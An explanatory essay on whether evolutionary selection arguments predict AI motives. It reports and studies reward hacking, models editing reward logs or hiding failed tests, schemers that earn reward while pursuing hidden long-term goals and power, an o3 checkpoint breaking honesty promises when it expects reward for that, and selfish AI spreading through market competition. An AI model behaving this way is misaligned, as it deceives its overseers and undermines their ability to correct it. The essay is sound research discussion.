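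### Whether reinforcement learning wears the inheritance away

Reinforcement learning can produce capable agents without any human text. Networks that began with random parameters have learned to play superhuman chess and Go without human games to imitate, so a human persona can't be what drives their play. As developers do more reinforcement learning on language models, those models may become less like David and more like the game-playing networks. A LessWrong commenter discussing *on the adolescence of technology* expects AI companies to create a superhuman researcher mostly by rewarding it for research. Its main drive would then be to do research, and any longer-term aims would be secondary.

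Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect the inheritance to last longer than that. A model that can simulate people already has flexible machinery for pursuing goals, and adapting it is simpler than building new machinery. They compare this to the forelimbs of vertebrates, which evolution repeatedly modified for new uses while keeping the same basic bones. The argument depends on the training tasks being ones that a humanlike character could plausibly do. It would be weaker if, for example, developers trained models to run hundreds of factories directly from industrial sensor data. Their impression, which they don't support with a measurement, is that the growth of post-training in 2025 did not make the persona selection model a worse predictor.

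Training could change a persona greatly, just as evolution can modify forelimbs until they look very different. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario quoted in the discussion of *the persona selection model*, developers first give a model the identity of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and then train it heavily to complete tasks. The training gradually changes the model's concept of honesty, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Gathering resources starts as a way of being helpful and becomes a goal in its own right. The Assistant is still the same character, but it has changed so much that it no longer resembles anyone in the pretraining text, and knowledge of human characters becomes a poor guide to it.

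The post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* gives a sign that this may already be happening. Models often reason in writing before they answer, and strong reinforcement learning can make that reasoning harder for people to read. If training only selected among humanlike characters, the post argues, the reasoning should stay humanlike. That would follow if the model treats its reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, but Marks and colleagues leave open whether it does. If the written reasoning is just working space for the network, it could become unreadable while the character who gives the answer stays much the same.

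Two papers offer indirect, mixed evidence. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in versions trained to follow instructions. Post-training rearranged these representations but didn't create them. That supports inheritance from human text, though instruction training is a much milder test than prolonged reinforcement learning. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) is more directly relevant. Its experiments gave models mathematics problems along with instructions to adopt various personas. Scores varied little with the persona in models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and more in models trained by imitation.

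A steady score could mean that a model has become worse at taking on a character, or that it plays the character and still gets the sums right. The paper treats faithful role-play as a separate ability and proposes a way to train models to recover it when a task requires it, which suggests that some loss is a real concern. But a model's tendency to play a poet on request differs from the humanlike traits of its usual Assistant character, and reinforcement learning might weaken one without affecting the other.

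Newer pretraining data contains much text about earlier chatbots, which already seems to influence the personas of current ones. Marks and colleagues suggest that each generation could build on the previous generation's idea of an AI assistant. Future models might then still behave like personas, but less human ones.

Heavier reinforcement learning would probably erode some inherited human traits faster than others. Panic that spoils a model's decisions lowers its reward, so training should tend to weaken it. Writing "our ancestors", as if the model were human, doesn't lower the reward, so that habit could survive for a long time. The human traits most likely to last are those that raise the reward or don't affect it.

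## Arguing from what training rewards

A model can acquire a trait that raises its reward whether or not people have that trait. The shared-selection inference relies on this. In premises, it runs:

1. Process P keeps what scores well.
2. Trait T scores well under P.
3. Variants with T are available to P.
4. So we should expect the resulting system to have T.

P might be a training run, or a market in which customers drop systems they don't like. The argument doesn't refer to human minds, and it uses evolution only as evidence for the second premise. Harari's remark about lying, for instance, supports a prediction about AI only if training also rewards lying.

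### What each premise needs

The first premise holds only if selection is strong and lasts long enough. Developers usually stop training well before a model earns the highest possible reward, so habits that slightly reduce reward can survive. Developers also test models after training and may retrain the ones they dislike, so a habit that training rewarded can still disappear.

The second premise is about what the scoring process rewards, which may not be what the developers want. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward depends partly on how many test cases it passes. If some tests contain mistakes, an agent that cares only about correct code will fail them. It will score lower than an agent that writes whatever code passes each test, so the motive the developers intended is not the fittest one.

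*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows how a gap between score and value can affect simulated models over many generations. Each model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had one number for how well it did on an alignment test and another for how much good it did in the world. Models that tested well left more copies. When the two numbers were unrelated, a quarter of the available beliefs were harmful but tested well, and by the end of the runs such beliefs made up about 35% of those the models held, because selection had removed beliefs that tested badly, whether they were harmful or not. When the numbers matched perfectly, no such beliefs remained. The beliefs and scores were invented, so the simulation doesn't measure how good real tests are, but it shows why the second premise has to be about the test.

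The third premise is easy to overlook. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model actually does. Similarly, the resistant RNA molecule in Spiegelman's experiment had to arise by a copying mistake before the chemical could favour it. Many current models probably never learn certain ways of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never try them during training. A model might also try a crude cheat early on, lose reward for it a few times, and never discover a subtler version that would have worked. Pretraining on human text makes many traits available from the start, including some that random trial and error might never find.

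Even when all three premises hold, a different trait may score as well as T or better. For example, concealing a failed test can raise a coding assistant's reward, but so can fixing the code. If the assistant can fix the code easily, we have much less reason to expect concealment.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a pattern in a network starts with 1% of the influence over the model's behaviour, and has a 5% advantage, meaning that each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.05. Its odds start at 1 to 99, so after t rounds they are

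(1/99) × 1.05^t

The pattern has about 10% of the influence after 50 rounds, 57% after 100 and more than 99% after 200. Biologists use the same formula for competing organisms. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* applies it to two strains of a bacterium living in cultured fruit-fly cells, and estimates one strain's advantage from how fast their ratio changes.

Real training is less regular than this example because a pattern's advantage can change as the rest of the network changes. But the example shows how much the result depends on a pattern's starting share. With the same advantage but a starting share of one in 10,000, a pattern has only 1.3% of the influence after 100 rounds. A pattern that starts at zero stays at zero, which is why the argument needs the third premise.

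### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, applies this kind of reasoning within a single network. The competitors are "cognitive patterns", computations such as the trash-grabbing robot's circuit, which gain or lose influence through the behaviour they cause. One rough way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it and see how much the probabilities of the model's actions change.

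Mallen and Shlegeris draw a causal graph for their coding agent. The agent's actions affect how many tests pass and how highly a reward model, a second AI that grades the work, rates the result, and these together determine the reward. The reward determines how much the pattern behind the actions will influence the system's behaviour in deployment, and that influence affects what happens in the world.

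To estimate how fit a motive is, we find its aim on the graph and ask whether pursuing that aim would increase the motive's influence. Suppose an agent wants to see a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If the only way to get one is to pass the tests, the logged number and the real reward rise together, and training strengthens the motive. If the agent can edit the log, it may do that instead, and then the real reward doesn't rise. The same motive can therefore be fit in a weak agent and unfit in a more capable one.

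Three kinds of motive turn out to be maximally fit, including those of fitness-seekers and schemers. **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward. **Schemers** want something they could bring about after being selected, so they seek reward only as a means to that goal, whereas some fitness-seekers want reward for its own sake. For example, a schemer that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run might earn high reward during training because it expects to make more paperclips once it is in use.

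The third kind is a **mixture of narrow motives**, which the essay calls a "kludge". One motive might be to pass tests and another to please the reward model, and each needs to work only where it applies. Anthropic researchers found a model roughly like this, which was motivated to exploit its reward when coding but behaved well in conversation. Varied training makes a mixture less likely, because each new kind of task requires another narrow motive, while a general motive such as reward-seeking already covers it. But a few narrow motives may be enough if developers use only a few scoring methods.

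All three kinds would behave the same way during training but could behave very differently afterwards. Schemers are the easiest to predict in one respect, since they would probably seek power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. Fitness-seekers would probably keep doing whatever seemed likely to be rewarded. A model with a mixture of motives might behave much as it did in training, or do something odd in a situation that none of its motives fitted.

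### Motives that training can't tell apart

Suppose the pattern in the worked example is two patterns. One, with 0.9% of the influence, aims to tell users the truth. The other, with 0.1%, aims to say whatever the grader will mark as true. If the grader is always right, both produce the same answers and both have the 5% advantage. After 100 rounds they have about 51% and 6% of the influence. The ratio is still nine to one, and more rounds would not change it. Selection gives us good reason to expect truthful answers in training, but no information about which motive produces them.

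The conserved ratio is a property of the replicator equation, the standard description of selection in evolutionary game theory. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed an idealised model that mixes several fixed ways of behaving. They proved that ordinary gradient training eventually eliminates every way of behaving that earns less than the best reward, but that among those tied for the best, whichever started ahead pulls further ahead. Training can therefore favour one of two equally rewarded motives because that motive had a head start. It would have favoured the grader-pleasing motive instead if that one had started with the larger share.

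*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Several goals can fit the same rewards. In research on simple game-playing agents, for example, an agent might be rewarded for reaching cheese that is always in the corner of a maze. An agent that wants the cheese then scores the same as one that wants the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls mazes like this "non-distinguishing", and researchers have to move the cheese to find out which goal the agent learned.

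Barzdukas and colleagues did something similar with a small language model. They first trained it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The questions were identical apart from the label. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although nothing in the second stage had penalised it for answering B.

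In another version, three characters refused questions labelled later than 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. Training on questions labelled 2025 moved the model mostly to the second character, and training on 2026 moved it to the third. It still refused every question labelled 2027. The experiments show that rewarding good behaviour can also strengthen bad behaviour linked to it, and that more training on recent tasks won't necessarily prevent this. They don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar, because the researchers had built the refusals in.

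### Looking for the motive directly

A motive can stay hidden as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so one way to find it is to change what the model believes about the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. The documents had to describe a conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might assume that its developers wanted the same thing.

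The researchers then gave the copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before reading any documents, the late version had broken the promise close to 87% of the time, so its honesty in the second case seems to have depended largely on thinking that honesty would be rewarded.

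The growing gap suggests that reward-seeking gained ground during training. If it had always earned exactly the same reward as doing what the developers intended, selection alone could explain this only if reward-seeking had a head start. More likely, the rewards differed slightly. A flawed grader sometimes gives more reward to a model that works out what the grader favors, and working this out is useful across many tasks. However, Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

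Asking for bad behaviour during training prevented broad misalignment in the insecure-code experiments, and it can also reduce the requested behaviour afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on programs that cheated by passing the visible test and failing the others. The model cheated less afterwards if the training instructions had included a request to cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so changing the wording alone wasn't enough. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time in training, when the prompt included an invitation to do so, and almost never once the researchers removed it.

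A model's motive depends on the instructions it gets during training as well as on the score, but changing the instructions doesn't fully control the motive. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic has used inoculation prompting, which changes these instructions, in training recent Claude models, but it gives only partial protection against cheating learned through reinforcement learning.

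### What breaks a tie

If several motives earn the same reward, other influences must determine which one a model develops. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences "implicit priors" and loosely compare the process to Bayesian updating, with reward as the evidence. The most likely motives combine high reward with a high starting probability, so a motive that earns slightly less reward can still be the most likely if its starting probability is high enough. Human personas learned in pretraining are one reason a motive might start out more probable.

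A single general goal may take fewer parameters to represent than many narrow ones, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over mixtures. Nearly all of the many possible long-term goals could motivate scheming, which might make schemers more likely than fitness-seekers. One commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that such counting arguments are invalid unless they draw on what neural networks tend to learn. The objection seems right, since relying on the count alone is the same mistake as inferring which minds developers will build from the number of possible minds.

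Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen's sequel essay, gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer needs some machinery for recognising when reward no longer serves its long-term goal. If that never happens in training, the machinery doesn't increase reward and may degrade, leaving an AI that simply seeks reward. The argument is plausible for an AI that never thinks about its long-term goal during training, but weaker for one that regularly reasons from that goal to the conclusion that it should earn reward, because that reasoning keeps part of the machinery in use.

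The order of training can matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most then learned to find a second object. Afterwards, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it went to first. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, though nothing in training required the choices to be this consistent.

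The agent kept its preferences from the first stage through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, such as their shape, the agent learned to value the new object's colour much less than it otherwise would have, because its existing preference for the shared feature was already enough to earn the reward. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

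Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model won't be much help if motives depend heavily on the path that training takes. Brown and Young had more encouraging results. They used a model with only a few variables to predict their agents' preferences quite accurately from the training history. But their agents were small networks looking for coloured shapes, and nobody has shown that a similar model would work for an AI trained on much of the internet.

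### Selection by developers

Developers can add a second round of selection after reward-based training by looking for bad motives. One proposal is an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. An AI that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows that accepting will stop developers from deploying it, whereas an AI that wants to keep its influence should refuse.

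The test can therefore separate two fitness-seekers that behaved identically in training. But if developers keep retraining until their models pass, the models that pass may include well-intentioned AIs, AIs that want influence, and schemers, all of which have a reason to refuse the offer. Redwood Research also warns that an AI trained on such tests may just learn not to believe the offer. The second premise then has to be about which motives pass the test, rather than which ones earn reward.

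### Reflection and culture

Mallen and Shlegeris's model starts from how training shapes a network's motives and largely leaves out how an AI might revise them through reflection. Oliver Habryka, commenting on their essay, expected reflection to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs. Mallen later agreed that the omission was important and said reflection might even be the dominant influence.

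Suppose training has given an AI separate motives to finish tasks, please users and avoid deleting files. Eventually these will conflict. An AI that can think about its own aims might decide that one of them was only a means to another, and drop it. It might also turn a narrow rule about files into a broad principle about leaving things as it found them. Training never scored either conclusion, so we couldn't have predicted it from what earned reward.

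Ideas can also spread between copies of an AI. If every copy can read from and write to the same memory, the notes that get reread and repeated will shape what later copies do, even if the network's parameters never change. Mallen compares this to human culture, which he thinks explains much human motivation that selection in our ancestors' environment doesn't. He expects the same of AI systems once they can work coherently for long periods. To predict such a system's motives, we would need to know what it has read and concluded since its training ended.

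## How natural selection and gradient descent differ

Evidence from evolution bears on AI training only to the extent that the two processes work alike. Mathematically, they are very close. Biologists predict how selection will change a population's average traits with Lande's equation:

Δz̄ = G β

Here z̄ is a list of average traits, such as body weight and running speed. The selection gradient β measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait. (*Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines it as the derivative of log mean fitness with respect to the mean trait.) G is a table showing how much each trait varies genetically and how closely the traits vary together. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters by

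Δθ = −η ∇L

Lande's equation for natural selection and the update rule for gradient descent both multiply a slope by a term that determines the step. Their signs differ only because selection increases fitness while training reduces error. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, writes that Lande's equation "is literally gradient ascent".

The biologist Steven Frank derives both from the Price equation, which describes any change in an average. In the form that Frank (2025) uses in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, it is

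Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

where θ is a trait and w is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The first term is the change that occurs because some variants leave more copies than others. The second is the change in the values themselves, for instance when mutation pushes them in one direction.

Suppose half a population has a trait value of 0 and half has a value of 1, with relative fitnesses of 0.8 and 1.2. In the next generation 60% have the value 1, so the average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This rise of 0.1 equals the trait's variance (0.25) times the slope of fitness on the trait (0.4). With several traits, the variance becomes the table G and the slope becomes β, which gives Lande's equation. Frank gets gradient descent by letting the variation shrink until only one list of parameters is left. The slope is then the ordinary gradient, and a step size that people choose replaces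 G.

Frank describes the resulting law as "not an empirical hypothesis". Bayesian updating and Newton's method fit it too, so the derivation doesn't show that evolution and AI training will produce the same traits. Grimmer objects that the law classifies algorithms without identifying an evolutionary process that could carry them out. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small sample of the data, faithfully simulates an asexual population if we add the right kind of random noise. Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, needs a small change first. The proof describes how a population climbs towards higher fitness, but it works for many different fitness functions, so it doesn't establish whether fitness comes from courage, honesty or correct answers to maths problems.

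### Traits that change together

Lande's equation also predicts changes in traits that selection doesn't favour. Suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, and selection acts only on the first, with a gradient of 1. Then

Δz₁ = (1 × 1) + (0.8 × 0) = 1

Δz₂ = (0.8 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 0.8

The second trait rises by 0.8 although it does not improve fitness. Biologists call this by-product of selection on the first trait a correlated response. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* uses the same arithmetic to separate the direct and indirect effects of pollinators on flowers.

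A trait can even increase while selection opposes it. If the second trait has a selection gradient of −0.5, it still rises by 0.3, because its correlation with the first trait raises it more than direct selection lowers it. According to *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution*, biologists often find that a trait hasn't evolved, or has moved in the opposite direction from the one they predicted, because it is correlated with something they didn't measure.

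In the simplest form of gradient descent, each parameter moves according to its own slope, so nothing like G links the parameters. But a network's behaviours share parameters, and this links the behaviours. Suppose we train a network on an input x and then look at its output f for another input x′. If the output is a single number and the step is small, the change is approximately

Δf(x′) ≈ −η K(x′, x) ∂L/∂f(x)

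K is the tangent kernel, the inner product of the two outputs' gradients, so it is large when the same parameters affect both outputs in the same way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny update. If K(x′, x) is 0.8 times K(x, x), the output we didn't train moves 80% as far as the one we did. The kernel therefore has the same role as G, but for behaviours instead of traits.

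Language models need a more complicated version of the formula because their outputs are lists of probabilities. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) splits the effect into the kernel, the size of the error on the training example, and a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests.

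Such links may help explain why training on insecure code makes models misbehave elsewhere. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, took two models already trained this way and collected harmful answers they gave to questions unrelated to code. They then compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 similar but secure ones. In one model, a randomly chosen insecure program had a gradient closer to those of the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure program did 86.5% of the time. In the other model, the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

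An experiment that changed the training data is stronger evidence. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples in a large post-training dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. A standard automated attack on safeguards succeeded up to 22% less often against models trained on the rest. Much of the removed data, including arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing, looked unlikely to weaken a model's safeguards.

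In animals, these correlations reflect genes and how the body develops. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) argues that selection gradually reshapes them by a process equivalent to learning in a network. In language models, they come largely from pretraining. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly at all in direction, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features the model already has. Long reinforcement learning might change them more.

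Even if fear and aggression rise together in an animal, we can't assume they will in a network. A language model might still link them because people write about them together, but we would be inferring that from human text.

### What training leaves out

A gene for sharp eyesight spreads only if the animals that carry it also eat, heal and escape from predators, so selection gives animals drives that keep the whole body going. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters according to its outputs, which the network can produce without feeding or repairing itself. The evolutionary reason to expect hunger, fear of injury, or a wish to survive for its own sake therefore doesn't apply to networks.

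In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) builds a broader argument on this difference. He says that AI development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well they perform tasks. None of this selection targets a system's own persistence, so by default the system applies its intelligence when given a task and has no drive to survive. Drexler accepts that an AI with final goals might want to survive to achieve them, but he objects that people apply this argument to any sufficiently intelligent system, whether or not it acts on final goals.

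Drexler's claim is about what happens "by default". In a footnote, he allows that self-preserving behaviour could come from reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of humans, designs that maintain goals over time, or economic pressure. Developers of AI agents already use the first two, so the exceptions may describe the most capable systems better than the default does. Drexler answers that motives acquired in these ways depend on particular choices, which developers can change.

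A training run usually changes one network repeatedly. A bad answer alters the network without ending it, and nothing in the run corresponds to having offspring. We therefore can't infer that a network will have a general fear of death, parental love, sexual jealousy or favouritism towards relatives just because selection produced them in animals.

Drexler adds that failed organisms affect later generations only by removing their genes, whereas a failed intermediate version of a network still helps determine the direction of the next change. This understates the role of failure in natural selection, since the decline of the less fit variant in the two-variant example helped move the average.

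Reinforcement learning can bring back a narrow version of death. If being hit ends a game and stops further reward, an agent will learn to avoid being hit. But it has learned to avoid only one thing that cuts off reward, and we would need more evidence to conclude that it would resist deletion.

Natural selection gives much less detailed feedback than gradient descent. An animal's number of descendants is a single result that reflects the combined effects of its eyesight, temper and resistance to disease. Backpropagation, the usual way of calculating a gradient, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. Reddy and colleagues note that this backward calculation normally takes about twice as much compute as running the network forwards. Testing a billion parameters one at a time would take at least a billion runs. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But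 Evolution* argues that under certain assumptions natural selection makes the same update on average as gradient descent, but far less efficiently.

Harmful genes can spread because they sit close to useful ones on a chromosome, and slightly harmful traits can survive because selection is too weak to remove them. We have less reason to expect such leftovers from gradient descent. However, reinforcement learning in its simplest form can reinforce useless actions, because one reward strengthens every action in a successful attempt. If a coding agent pointlessly renames a file while writing a correct program, the update also makes the renaming more likely, and it may take many more attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

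Precise feedback also allows some changes that evolution can't make. Frank points out that a population can't evolve in a direction in which its members don't vary, even if the change would greatly increase fitness. When gradient descent learns from examples, it doesn't need existing variants, because it calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A trait's absence from nature is therefore weak evidence that networks will lack it. Reinforcement learning is more like evolution, because it can strengthen only behavior that the model tries.

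Developers choose the score used to train a model, and they revise it after seeing what it produces. Natural selection has no designer who can notice an unwanted trait and change what counts as fitness. So we can't infer that a model will share a human trait if that trait was useful only for something the training score ignores. If people seek status because rank once brought our ancestors food and mates, rewarding a model for working code gives us no similar reason to expect it to seek status.

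Drexler thinks selection for usefulness resembles the breeding of domestic animals, and that it creates a different danger from the one a struggle for survival creates. Systems may become very good at giving people what they appear to want while weakening people's judgement, much as social media algorithms increase engagement while causing addiction and polarisation. Choosing the score therefore changes which bad results we should expect, but doesn't guarantee a good one.

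**Rivals for food and mates.** Most training runs, like the growth of Lewontin's bacteria, involve no struggle over scarce resources. Patterns inside a network may compete for influence, but the network as a whole has no rival for its data or electricity. Ordinary training therefore gives no reason to expect territoriality, envy or a wish to outrank others. However, developers can train agents against each other in games, and companies' finished models compete for customers. In those cases, predictions should be based on the particular contest, because a contest won by cooperating rewards different habits from one won by intimidation.

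### Genomes, code and weights

A genome contains instructions for building a brain that can learn, but it doesn't store what the brain learns. When an animal dies, that knowledge is lost unless others have picked it up. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates that each brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates before selection slightly changes the mix of genes in the population, assuming two updates per second and a 20-year generation. A network's weights, by contrast, store what it has learned, and developers can copy them exactly.

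This bottleneck affects which motives evolution can build. Genes have to set up an animal's drives before it understands anything. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses taste as an example. It was easier for genes to link the taste of sugar to pleasure than to build in a concept of nutrition and make us care about it.

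A language model already has concepts such as nutrition, honesty and approval when post-training begins, so training can attach reward to them directly. Crude sensory cravings like those evolution gave humans are therefore a poor prediction for language models. A model may still learn a bad substitute for what its developers wanted, such as flattery instead of helpfulness, but it does so because flattery earned reward, not because it lacked the concept of helpfulness.

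The bottleneck also makes it unclear what we should compare with a genome. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) pairs genes with a network's weights, and an organism's traits with the activity of its neurons. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead pairs the genome with the program that developers write to train a model. He pairs learning within a lifetime with training, and an adult's thoughts and actions with the trained model. His comparison leaves out evolution because engineers design the program themselves.

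The first pairing describes well how selection or training changes a list of numbers. Byrnes's is better for asking where knowledge and motives come from, since an adult's motives depend on both innate rewards and decades of learning. It also suggests that people who want a biological model of AI training should study how children acquire values more than how our species acquired its genes.

### The dispute over the analogy

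The best-known use of evolution in arguments about AI motives concerns the gap between what a process selects for and what its products want. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets the argument out, before criticising it, roughly as follows:

1. Evolution is like a loss function on which we train a model.
2. Humans don't want to minimise that loss.
3. So AIs won't want to minimise the loss on which we train them.

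Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent, like natural selection, can produce motives that differ from what it selects for. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, yet people want good food, friendship and joy, and many use contraception. They argue that gradient descent likewise amplifies whatever mechanism most easily improves performance, which needn't be a desire for what the developers had in mind. They compare developers to natural selection because developers reward results without understanding the structures that produce them.

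Byrnes expected people to design AI's learning algorithm themselves, just as engineers who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding flying machines. He also expected a general AI to keep learning as it worked. He rejects the idea that an automated search will design AI as evolution designed the brain. Under that idea, people run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which does most of the design work and finds an inner algorithm that is generally intelligent by itself.

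As a forecast, this looks weaker now than in 2021. People did design the learning algorithms behind current language models, but most of the mechanisms inside the models came from training, and the models can do long tasks without changing their weights. One could therefore compare the weights to the genome after all, and what a model picks up during a task to lifetime learning. But this doesn't restore the bottleneck, because the weights already contain a great deal of knowledge before the task starts.

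Pope argues mainly against the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI abilities suddenly leap ahead and methods of controlling AI stop working. People who predict it often point out that human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope attributes that growth to culture. If only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI training doesn't discard a billion steps of learning for every step it keeps, so AI could not make a similar leap by starting to keep what it learns.

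Pope applies the same reasoning to motives. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument treats modern humans as a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. Pope argues that each person learns afresh from the rewards of their own lifetime, so ancient and modern people are more like two models trained on different data. The difference between them therefore isn't evidence of how one trained model will behave in new surroundings.

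This seems right about much of what people value, but it doesn't answer the example of the taste for sugar. Selection shaped that reward when sugar was scarce, and it still operates where soft drinks are plentiful. If we compare innate rewards with the scores that developers write, the example suggests that a score can work well in the circumstances its developers foresaw and badly in others. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model will faithfully learn what the score rewards.

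To show why a shared outcome can be misleading, Pope imagines a car company, EVO-Inc, whose cars sometimes explode because its owners use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers would have nothing to learn from those explosions. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thezvi pointed out that EVO-Inc would also have dominated the market and built the most functional cars in the world. Pope answered that the two situations still have completely different causal structures. If so, EVO-Inc's success makes its methods more interesting, but it doesn't make explosions more likely for companies that don't use them. To support the evolution analogy, its defenders need to identify a mechanism that natural selection and gradient descent share.

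*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* tries to repair the comparison by arguing that training a model for a particular task is closer to breeding than to unguided selection, since breeding at least involves someone who chooses. Yudkowsky and Soares think that any method of growing a superintelligence is likely to run into complications, even one with no parallel in biology. Their conclusion therefore depends less on evolution, but evolution also gives it less support.

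Given these differences, evolution serves only as an existence proof that selection for one thing can produce creatures that want another. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and experiments on neural networks are better evidence that it happens in training at all. For example, some agents trained to find cheese in a maze headed for the corner where the cheese had usually been, even when it was elsewhere, and interpreting that result doesn't require a theory of genomes.

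### Claims that need organisms

Some predictions about AI require only that optimisation keeps what works. For example, a model will lie more often if the grader rewards its lies. Abilities that help with many tasks, such as planning, should spread through a network's behaviour for the same reason. Predicting correlated responses, in which selecting for one behaviour also changes another, requires only one more assumption, that the behaviours share parameters. None of these predictions requires a population, a body or a rival, so the differences between evolution and training do little to weaken them.

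Other predictions depend on organisms persisting, reproducing and competing. These include a drive to survive for its own sake, favouritism towards kin, and a wish for high rank. To apply them to an AI, we would have to show that something in its training or its market has the same role as survival or reproduction.

Harari's remark combines lying with wanting to survive. A reward is enough to explain the lying, but wanting to survive needs a separate explanation. In animals, the explanation is that those without the drive left fewer descendants.

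## Selection between AI systems: breeding and uncontrolled competition

Finished AI models have something like offspring and rivals, while a network in training has no offspring and usually no rivals. Developers choose which models to release and build on, customers switch between them, and companies imitate whatever sells. This competition between finished systems is probably the closest thing in AI development to survival and reproduction.

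The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this competition will produce selfish machines. The argument has three steps:

1. AI systems in a competitive economy meet Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection applies to them.
2. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits.
3. The most successful AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. For example, a company that has to save money will probably drop an AI system it could switch off in an afternoon before one that half its departments depend on, so the second system lasts longer without intending to. An agent that obeys the law only when someone might notice also has more options than one that always obeys it. Companies that use the less scrupulous agent may do better, and their rivals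 may copy them.

Natural selection sometimes favours altruism, mainly towards relatives or those who can help in return. Hendrycks expects neither kind of altruism to protect humans, because AI systems aren't our relatives and will gain little from our help once they surpass us.

### The example of dogs

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Many breeds have nonetheless become meek and obedient, because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't breed from them. The traits that selection produces depend on who selects and for what, since animals in the wild tend to leave more descendants if they look after themselves, while dogs under human control leave descendants if a breeder wants more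 dogs like them.

If Boudry and Friederich are right, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses in his argument. The claim that natural selection applies to AI is true only if the term includes breeding, but the claim that it favours selfishness is about selection that nobody directs.

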